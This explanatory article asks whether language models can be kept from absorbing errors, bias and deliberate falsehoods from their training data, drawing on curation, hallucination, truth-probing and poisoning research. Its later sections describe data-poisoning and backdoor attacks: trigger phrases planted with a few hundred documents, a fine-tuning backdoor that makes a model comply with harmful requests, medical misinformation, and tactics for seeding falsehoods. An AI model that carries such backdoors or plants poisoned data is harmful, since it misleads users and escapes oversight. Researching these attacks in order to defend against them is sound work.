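# Whether AI systems can be kept from being corrupted by flaws in their training data

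## What are the flaws in training data, and what would it mean to contain them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model learns to predict from a corpus, the text its developers train it on, and much of that text usually comes from the public web. The web contains mistakes, prejudice and deliberate falsehoods, which a model can reproduce.

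Containment means keeping flaws in the corpus from causing false, prejudiced or harmful output, by whatever means. Developers do some of this before training, when they select, remove, weight or label text (data curation), and more afterwards, when they train the model further. Laws can also place duties on the companies that build models. Specialists disagree about how far any of this can succeed, partly because they have different flaws in mind and different standards of success.

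### How a language model is made

Most AI companies disclose little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models, so outsiders can follow the process from web pages to the finished chatbot.

To collect its corpus, the Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gathered up to the end of 2024. Their software discarded spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. The team then scored each page for quality, using a program built to distinguish chatbot conversations, instructions and plain-language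 explanations from ordinary web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles those conversations, instructions and explanations. None of these filters checks whether a statement is true. The final mix came to about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), of which Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

Pretraining is the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For the larger Olmo model, this took about 47 days, including two shorter stages on more selective text, and used up to 1,024 specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given.

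Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions, and for Olmo 3 it took about nine days. The developers trained the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks with automatic rewards, including mathematics problems and programming exercises that software can check. Many developers also have people rate answers and train the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. When the public uses the model, its weights normally stay fixed. The model produces answers using those weights and the prompt, and some products add pages fetched by a search engine to the prompt.

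### What pretraining rewards

Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." When training reaches the word "is", the model gives a probability to every token that could follow, and the procedure computes a penalty (treating "Canberra" as a single token for simplicity):

penalty = −log p(Canberra | The capital of Australia is)

The penalty is small if the model gave "Canberra" a high probability and large if it gave a low one. If another page in the corpus reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the procedure applies the same formula to "Sydney" and makes that word more likely, because the formula doesn't account for which city is actually the capital.

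Suppose the opening words occur 1,000 times, 900 times with Canberra and 100 times with Sydney, and nothing in the surrounding text distinguishes the two groups. A model that gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10% has an average penalty of about 0.33, using natural logarithms. A model that gives them 99% and 1% is more accurate about Australia but has a higher average penalty, about 0.47. The model that matches the proportions in the corpus, errors included, has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call this kind of fitting density estimation, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the basic goal of pretraining.

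True and false claims are easier to tell apart in real text than in the example, because the surrounding text usually differs. An atlas reads differently from a careless forum post, so a model can learn to predict "Canberra" in one and "Sydney" in the other. How far models learn to tell true from false in this way is an empirical question.

### Four kinds of flaw

Honest error is the most familiar flaw in training data. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns, and decades later a scanning process joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, producing "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri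 (2025) fed snippets of the original papers to several models. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl. Filtering out documents that contain the phrase would be easy, but it would also remove every article explaining that the phrase is a mistake.

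A corpus can be prejudiced even if every sentence in it is true. If newspaper reporters mention a suspect's nationality only when the suspect is foreign, each report may be accurate, but a model that learns from them which words occur together will link foreigners with crime more strongly than the crime figures justify. Such a model is biased in the sense that it gives a false picture of a group. People also use the word "bias" for an accurate picture of an unjust state of affairs. If most chief executives are men, a model that usually writes "he" for a chief executive matches both its corpus and the world, so someone who objects to that output is not objecting to an error.

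Some people deliberately plant text, including falsehoods, in a corpus to change how models behave, which researchers call data poisoning. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not yet been reviewed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, by April Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini and ChatGPT repeated the fiction too, although at least one of the papers stated that it was made up. The case is weaker evidence about training than it appears, because some chatbots search the web while they answer and may have found the fake papers without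 those papers ever entering a corpus.

Missing or lopsided coverage is harder to spot because there is no false sentence to find. The web pages in Olmo 3's training data are in English and stop at the end of 2024, so the model can learn very little Yoruba from them and nothing about what happened in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with contributions from more than 100 experts, lists weaker performance in languages less common in the training data among the shortcomings of current systems.

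Such gaps also produce false answers that no one ever wrote. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. GPT-3's microscopy error was unlike these because the model had a phrase to copy and kept returning to it. An answer that changes between attempts therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model made it up.

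Hallucination is the usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact, whether the model copied it from the corpus or made it up. The two kinds need different remedies. Deleting a false sentence from the corpus may stop a model from copying it, but won't stop the model from making up a birthday that the corpus never contained. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to some errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

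### What it would take to track the truth

A model can give a right answer by luck, so counting right answers does not settle whether it has any dependable connection to the facts. The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test for such a connection in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), and an abridged version appeared as Nozick (1988), *Knowledge and Scepticism*. Suppose that a statement p is true and that a person believes it. The belief tracks the truth if two further conditions hold:

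- if p were not true, the person would not believe it;
- if p were true, the person would believe it.

The second condition requires the belief to survive small changes in the circumstances, so it is not redundant even though p is true and the person believes it. Nozick illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed, and the newspapers report the death in their first edition. Later, every newspaper in the country falsely denies it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. That belief is correct but does not track the truth, because the person would have been fooled like everybody else after a glance at the later editions.

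Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one, not everything logically possible (Baumann 2008, *Is Knowledge Safe?*). Philosophers still argue about whether tracking is the right definition of knowledge, and Mitchell Barrington has assembled thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory. Tracking remains a useful test of how an answer depends on a fact, however that argument ends.

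The test applies to a model's answers, whether or not the model has beliefs. A model's answer depends on its prompt and its weights, and the weights depend on the corpus and post-training. If a fact had been different but all of these had stayed the same, the answer would have been the same too. By this standard, a model working from text alone does not track any facts.

But that verdict is too quick, because in the situations Nozick had in mind, the text would usually change along with the fact. If Australia had put its capital elsewhere, atlases and news reports would name that city, and so would a model trained on them. The model's answer tracks the truth through the people who wrote the text. It doesn't track the truth when their writing didn't depend on the fact, as with bixonimania, or when the fact has changed since the developers collected the training text.

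Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes a similar distinction, using "truth-tracking" in a looser sense than Nozick's. Reynolds separates correction that a model inherits, because earlier writers checked their claims against the world, from live correction, in which a new discrepancy can still change the answer. After training, a new fact can affect the answer only through something added to the model, such as a search tool, a measuring instrument or a human reviewer. Inherited correction favors truth only if the earlier writers were correcting for truth. Propaganda can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a scientific literature, even though its writers made their corrections to persuade.

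Harman's newspaper example also applies to data curation. If a developer removed the false denials from a corpus, a model trained on it would correctly report the dictator's death. If the same developer would have removed the reports of the death had the dictator survived, the model's answer tracks the truth through the developer's judgement. If the developer merely preferred first editions, the model is in the same position as the lucky reader.

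### The case that flaws persist, and the replies

The pessimist's argument runs as follows:

1. Corpora contain falsehood and prejudice.
2. Pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, whether or not the text is true.
3. No later stage has enough independent access to the truth to correct what the model absorbed.
4. So the flaws persist in the model's output.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, defend something close to each step. They point out that nobody consistently fact-checks training data, and call language models "incidental truth tellers", right some of the time because reliable information happens to be frequent in the corpus. They doubt that human ratings can fix this, because raters tend to favour answers that are assertive or that match what they already think. They think most technical fixes come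 after the fact and are partial at best.

Optimists can dispute every step of the argument. They answer the claim about corpora by saying that developers choose what goes in. The Olmo team kept fewer than one in 25 of the web documents they started with, and even Wachter and colleagues accept that extensive curation and annotation can improve reliability. But discarding text in bulk is different from recognising false text, and the Olmo team attempted only bulk removal with its filters.

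One reply to the claim about pretraining, given earlier, is that a model may match its corpus best by learning which kinds of text are reliable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes changing the training data itself. Most sources would be rewritten as records of someone making a claim, with details such as the source and date. The false sentence about Sydney would become the true statement that a certain web page names Sydney as the capital. Training would then aim at calibrated probabilities, meaning that claims to which the model gives 80% should turn out true about 80% of the time. This would remove the reward for repeating an error as fact. But the proposal has no finished method for rewriting the sources. It also assumes that no adversary has selected the observations, so it offers little protection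 against planted falsehoods.

The pessimist's third premise, the claim about later stages, is the most vulnerable. It holds reasonably well for human approval, since a rater who does not check an answer can reward only how good it seems. It does not hold for a proof checker or a test that runs a program, because these compare the output with a standard that does not depend on the rater's opinion. Reynolds accepts that such checks correct a model during training, but only on the matters they cover. A model that has practised arithmetic against a checker still cannot confirm today's sales figure. Search can supply newer facts, but it can also return unreliable material, which for a time included two papers on bixonimania. The premise is therefore false for much of mathematics and programming, but stronger for medicine, history or politics, where easy and conclusive checks are rare.

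### Degrees of containment

The word "enough" in that premise could refer to any of several standards. The strictest is that no flaw in the corpus ever affects the output. Wachter and colleagues argue that fixing falsehoods completely before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth to measure the model against, and nobody has one. An optimist can concede that this standard is out of reach without weakening their case much, because few uses require perfection.

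Avoiding errors is also a poor goal by itself because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes none. Any sensible standard has to count abstentions, the questions a model declines, as well as wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, while another gets 65 right and 5 wrong and declines 30. The first would be better for a pub quiz, where wrong answers do little harm, but a pharmacist would want the second because a wrong answer could hurt a patient.

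A more modest standard tolerates errors if the model's stated confidence is calibrated well enough for users to tell which answers to check. The most practical standard is an error rate low enough for a particular use, given who will check the output and how much harm a mistake would do. By that standard, containment already succeeds in some uses and fails in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

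A model with an acceptable average error rate can still fail seriously. If it gets one answer in 100 wrong, its mistakes may be spread across every subject, or nearly all of them may be in one language, about one group of people, or on a question that somebody set out to corrupt.

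## Can a model trained on mixed text learn to tell true from false?

Early tests suggested that models pick up popular mistakes from their training data. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition or misconception. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. At its best, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access did so for 94%. Declining to answer counted as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

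Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had reason to expect this, because a larger model matches its training text more closely and so more faithfully repeats what people often write. But they also made the test hard for GPT-3 by discarding, for just over half of the questions, any candidate that it consistently answered correctly. The 58% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-3 was right in ordinary use.

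Current models score close to the human level on a 2025 version of the test, in which they choose between one right and one wrong answer. That score is hard to interpret because the right answers differ from the wrong ones in style, as Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover*. They gave a simple statistical classifier six features of each answer, including its length and the number of negative words, but not the question. It still sorted right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They have since released a cleaned set of 476 pairs in which these features barely help identify the right answer.

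Even a perfect test of a finished chatbot could not show what pretraining contributed, because post-training also steers models away from well-known misconceptions. Researchers isolate the effect of pretraining by training models from scratch on text in which they control every falsehood.

### Random and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on worked mathematics problems. Each of 5,000 problems appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format, so a model could not use frequency or style to tell which solution was right. The errors were random in some corpora and coherent in others, meaning that a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

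The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the right solution more probability than a wrong one. This can mislead. Suppose that half the solutions to some kind of problem are right, and the other half divide equally among five wrong forms. A model that merely matches these proportions gives 0.5 to the right solution and 0.1 to each wrong one. The right solution beats any single rival by five to one, yet the model has no preference for truth, because it gives as much probability to error in total as to the right answer. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probability of every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

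share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong 1) + P(wrong 2) + …)

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. A share above 50% means the model gives the right solution more probability than its frequency in the corpus warrants.

In the largest model in the main experiment, which had 86 million weights, the right solution had a share of 59.0% against random errors. Comparing it with only the one wrong solution in the corpus gave 77.6%, which exaggerates the advantage about threefold. A second corpus, built differently, gave 59.4%. The three smaller models showed no preference for the right solution on the main corpus. But small models spread some of their probability over solutions that appear nowhere in the corpus, which could hide a weak preference.

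Against coherent errors, the share ranged from 43.5% in the smallest model to 48.8% in the largest. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and a shorter text tends to get a higher probability, so these figures don't mean that the models favoured falsehood. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov found much the same with paragraphs from Wikipedia after replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, about what guessing would produce.

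The word "compression" in the title refers to Krestnikov's original explanation that a model can store one true rule in less space than a mass of unrelated errors. The current version of the paper no longer claims to have shown this. In one experiment, going from one false rule to two left the true answer's share of the probability almost unchanged, moving it from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model's success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, which looked like strong support, but only because the same false probability was divided between two rivals. False rules that required the model to store more and more numbers did not raise the true answer's share either.

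The share did depend on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights on corpora that differed in how the wrong solutions were produced. In one corpus, the wrong solution added one of ten numbers to a product, and the last digit of a figure in the problem determined which one. For example, if the digit 3 means adding 7, then 23 × 14, which is 322, appears with the wrong answer 329, and a model that has learned these pairings of digits and numbers can predict this. Another corpus used a fixed but more complicated rule, which the models failed to learn.

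| How the corpus chose its wrong solutions | Share of the right solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a complicated rule that the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule for each type of problem | 49.3–50.7% |
| By a ten-number table that the models could learn to use | 43.1–44.7% |

Errors from the complicated rule were perfectly systematic, but they had about the same effect as random ones. Errors therefore seem to be at a disadvantage to correct answers unless the model can learn the pattern behind them. If so, a more capable model might learn patterns that a smaller model cannot, and filter out fewer of those errors.

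The share of about 43% doesn't show that the models came to favour the false system. When Krestnikov compared the right solution only with the wrong one that the table selects, the right solution still had 65.1% of the probability in a model with 474 million weights. The remaining false probability lay on other wrong solutions. The models may have leaned towards the false system, or they may have been less sure of the right answer, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

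A coherent error doesn't always survive, although it did in all but one test of a single false rule. In the exception, Krestnikov used a rule that added the same fixed number to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. The rule was fully coherent, yet the right solution kept a share of 55.6% in the model with 86 million weights, and more in the smallest model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

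Because a chatbot gives one answer at a time, it is more likely to be right when the errors in its training data are scattered, even if it has no preference for truth. Suppose 30% of the texts on some question are right, and the other 70% are divided equally among ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 7%, so a model that matches these proportions and always gives its most probable answer will be right. If the 70% all give the same wrong answer, the model will be wrong. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-weight models write their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The frequency of errors also mattered a great deal. When coherent errors made up 60% of a corpus, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 72% of pairs.

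These models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. The corpora also lack evidence about who is speaking, which real text has in abundance.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a theory on this idea in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They assume that true statements tend to occur near true ones, and false statements near false ones.

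In their simplified corpus, each text makes two claims, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. A truthful text gets both right. An untruthful text fills in each answer at random from the list of possible answers. Suppose that 80% of texts are truthful, that there are 100 possible answers, and that the first claim in a text is right. A truthful text was certain to get it right, whereas an untruthful one had a chance of 1 in 100. By Bayes' rule:

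P(truthful | first claim right) = 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.8 / 0.802 ≈ 0.9975

After one correct claim, the probability that the text is truthful rises from 80% to about 99.75%. It falls to zero after a wrong claim, because truthful texts in this corpus contain no errors.

The inference helps the model predict the second claim. A model that ignores the first claim must give the right answer to the second a probability of 80.2% in every text. A model that uses the first claim can raise this to about 99.8% after a right answer and lower it to 1% after a wrong one. This reduces its average penalty on the second claim from about 1.41 to 0.93, using the same logarithmic formula as for Canberra and Sydney. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for working out whether a text is truthful, even though nobody has labelled any statement as true or false.

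Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on such text and found that the ability developed in two stages. In one typical run, a model memorised the right answers within about 1,000 training steps, but its internal numbers separated truthful texts from untruthful ones only after about 7,500. A mathematical analysis of an even simpler model suggests that the model compares the answer in the text with the one it has memorised, and that its internal numbers differ depending on whether the two match.

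But a model that can tell false text from true may use that ability to continue false text with more falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability it assigned to the correct answer in the next one was about 4.5 times lower than after true sentences. This makes sense when the task is to predict text from an unreliable source, but it is a defect in a chatbot answering a confused user.

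The theory's starting assumption also has rather weak support. Ravfogel and colleagues checked it against 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to be true or false. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that peace talks did not take place would count as "false". And in the simplified corpus, the true answer to a question is the most frequent one. If most texts named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same mechanism would treat the texts that named Canberra as unreliable.

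*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed a broader account, the persona hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns to group sources that share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and only some of these groups are mostly truthful. The model infers from a prompt which group the text belongs to and continues in the same manner.

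To test this, Joshi and colleagues further trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. On other questions from the test, about unrelated facts, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Similar amounts of training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. Since the true answers used in training contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the researchers concluded that the training had moved the model towards a truthful persona.

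Some of the improvement may have been stylistic. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the classifier that Namjoo and colleagues built relied mainly on negative words. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, Alpaca improved from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

Joshi and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an experiment with invented arithmetic, because they could decide which sources were reliable. Every equation named its source, and every operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying an operation to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one corpus, some sources were reliable on all four operations and another was unreliable on all four. When a new source used three operations correctly, the model predicted that it would use the fourth correctly too.

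In the other corpus, each established source was right about only two operations, with little overlap between sources. Every true meaning still appeared somewhere, but the true statements no longer came from one kind of author. The model predicted that the most truthful new source would get the fourth operation wrong, because the established source it most resembled got it wrong.

Real sources often resemble those in the second corpus. A newspaper may report carefully on politics but not on medicine, and a model that has learned to rely on its political coverage may rely on its medical coverage too. Joshi and colleagues also can't say which features define a truthful persona. If the features are superficial, such as a scholarly tone, anyone who can imitate that tone can gain the same credibility, as the invented papers on bixonimania did.

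### Truth directions and their critics

Researchers have also looked for representations of truth inside models. As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the sentence is true. If a very simple probe succeeds, the activations for true and false sentences lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and researchers call the direction across it a truth direction. They disagree about whether such directions represent truth or something that usually goes with it.

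Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and tested it on Meta's LLaMA model. The probe was right about 82% of the time on scientific statements. When such statements contained a "not", as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. The probe had evidently found some feature that accompanied truth in its training examples but not in negated statements.

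Better examples probably would not fully solve the problem of training a probe to detect truth. Researchers need statements they can confidently label true or false, which rules out most controversial or uncertain claims. Nearly all the remaining true statements are also widely accepted and easy to look up. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" would score just as well on them as one that detected truth.

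Another method uses no labels and looks for a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Levinstein and Herrmann show that this consistency cannot single out truth either, because the probabilities for "this statement is true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to one. They leave open whether models have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of the truth might well help a model to predict text, and that whether a model does so is a question for experiment.

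Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of this criticism. They used simple statements and their opposites, and tested models from Meta's Llama 2 family with up to 70 billion weights. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the size of two numbers could judge Spanish-English translations with more than 95% accuracy. Probes that relied on a feature specific to one topic or sentence pattern would be very unlikely to do this.

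The probes also weren't just detecting probable wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to recognise probable wording did worse than chance on sentences like this.

They also showed that the models use this information. When they shifted the activations along the truth direction, Llama 2 labelled many false statements as true, and true ones as false. But a direction taken from merely probable text also had a sizeable effect, which they could not explain. They acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from what is "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial.

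Later studies have cleared up some of the technical objections. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that in the early layers of a Llama model, a probe trained on positive statements got negated ones almost exactly backwards. Probes in the middle layers handled both. A probe can therefore fail on "not" because it reads too early a layer. They also found that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts, and become unreliable when the model has to count or calculate in several steps. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more favourable. It found a consistent truth direction only in some models, generally the more capable ones, but in those models probes carried over well to new subjects and sentence forms.

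A truth direction might still reflect only what the model is about to say. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this by training Llama 3.3 to play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". The model played its parts convincingly, but the probe's scores for the outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Joshi and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic models, where probes could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation before the model gave either.

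Even so, the probes may be measuring something other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) put eight earlier probes through three tests in which truth conflicted with a feature that normally accompanies it. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt made a false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the model played a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, only the wrong answer followed an instruction about brackets. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with an instruction.

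A probe can pass these tests without detecting truth. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to find knowledge that the model has and contradicts, so they left out every question that the model got wrong in its normal role as an assistant. Their probe can therefore recover what the assistant would ordinarily say, but the tests could not show how the probe behaves when the assistant is sincerely mistaken. Other work suggests caution even about using probes to find knowledge that a model contradicts. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors and found that they worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for lies. But the three that relied on activations or probabilities did much worse on models that had acquired their hidden beliefs through training.

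None of these experiments resolves the objection about common belief. If people would write the same things whether or not a widely accepted claim was true, the probe would classify the claim the same way in both cases, and so fail Nozick's first condition. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), further training on false documents led probes to classify some of the falsehoods as true. A truth direction can be used to detect when a model contradicts what it learned from its corpus, but not to establish that the corpus was right.

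### Which falsehoods training filters out

Pretraining works best against scattered mistakes on subjects where the truth is also well represented. If many people misremember a date in different ways, no single wrong date gets much probability, and Krestnikov's results suggest that the right one may get slightly more than its frequency in the text would give it. The evidence for this extra gain comes from small models and mathematics. Most memory slips and typing errors are probably scattered in this way.

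Falsehoods that occur mainly in recognisable kinds of text are harder to deal with. A model can learn that a certain kind of website is unreliable and leave its claims out of encyclopedia-style answers. But the claims remain in the model, and a prompt in the style of that website can make the model repeat them.

A popular misconception is harder to filter because people repeat it in similar words, often in otherwise reliable sources. If it is also more common than the correction, a model that matches the corpus will repeat it. Even a perfect detector of false statements would not flag the crime reporting described earlier, since every report is accurate.

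In all the training experiments above, the corpus also contained the right answer, so the model had a chance to learn it. But "vegetative electron microscopy" had few corrections when it first spread, and bixonimania had no earlier literature at all. Someone who plants a falsehood on purpose can aim for this situation by picking a subject nobody else has written about, keeping the story consistent and writing it up like a journal article.

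## How little false text does it take to change what a model says?

Researchers used to measure planted text as a percentage of the corpus, and one earlier experiment assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of two or three pages each. If an attack's success depends on this percentage, large models have some natural protection, because an attacker must plant more text as the corpus grows.

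In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found no such protection against at least one kind of attack. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 training runs.

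The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In this case, a model with the backdoor would write normally until it met a certain phrase, and then produce gibberish. The researchers compared what each model wrote with and without the phrase, using a measure called perplexity, which comes from the same penalty that pretraining minimises:

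perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in every model size they tested, but the attack did not work with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the corpus, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. One person can plausibly put a few hundred pages on the web, and a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues therefore argue that such attacks become easier as models grow.

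They also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution. Another likely reason is that the trigger occurs nowhere in the clean text, so no amount of clean text contradicts the poisoned documents. By contrast, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that general damage to a model, measured by perplexity on clean text, rose with the share of corrupted tokens, roughly as a power law. A few hundred bad pages in a huge corpus would therefore barely affect a model's ordinary writing, even if they were enough to install a backdoor.

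The result has several limits. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a half-trained model switch from English to German. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. The speed at which it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they could not explain why.

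The researchers also tested a more worrying backdoor during fine-tuning, a short further round of training on a specialised set of examples. They taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. But they did not test whether any backdoor from pretraining would survive the full post-training that a commercial chatbot receives.

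### False medical claims

A false claim about a vaccine is harder to notice than gibberish and, unlike gibberish, can mislead people. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public corpus. They replaced a small part of the text with medical misinformation, trained models on the result, and reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote about medical topics.

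The smallest share of false text that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a model with 4 billion weights. That was 2,000 articles with false claims about vaccines in a corpus of about 100 billion tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". According to TechSpot, a little over 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information. The 4.8 percent increase is presumably in percentage points, because a relative rise of that size from such a low level would have been too small to detect in a few hundred passages.

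More than nine in ten answers contained no such error, so Tangermann's headline is too strong when it goes on to call the whole model compromised. But TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical topics that the planted articles did not cover.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, including questions from doctors' licensing exams. A few extra harmful passages in every hundred about vaccines would hardly affect the score on an exam that covers all of medicine, and choosing from a list of answers is a different task from writing a paragraph. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a commentary for clinicians, concludes from this that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

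Alber and colleagues had more success checking what the models wrote against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in three-part form, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Theirs contained 416,302 such facts about 21,706 medical concepts, which software had extracted from the research literature. The check works in three steps:

1. A language model breaks a passage down into three-part statements.
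2. A search program matches the terms in each statement to the closest ones in the graph.
3. The program flags a statement if the graph does not contain it, and reverses the verdict for a negative statement such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke".

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 80.3%, so about one in five flagged passages was not harmful. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that these results depend heavily on the graph. With another medical database that held only about 11% of the true relationships, recall rose to 94.5%, but precision fell to 72.1% because the check also flagged many true statements that the database lacked. For the same reason, the check would flag a correct medical discovery until somebody added it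 to the graph.

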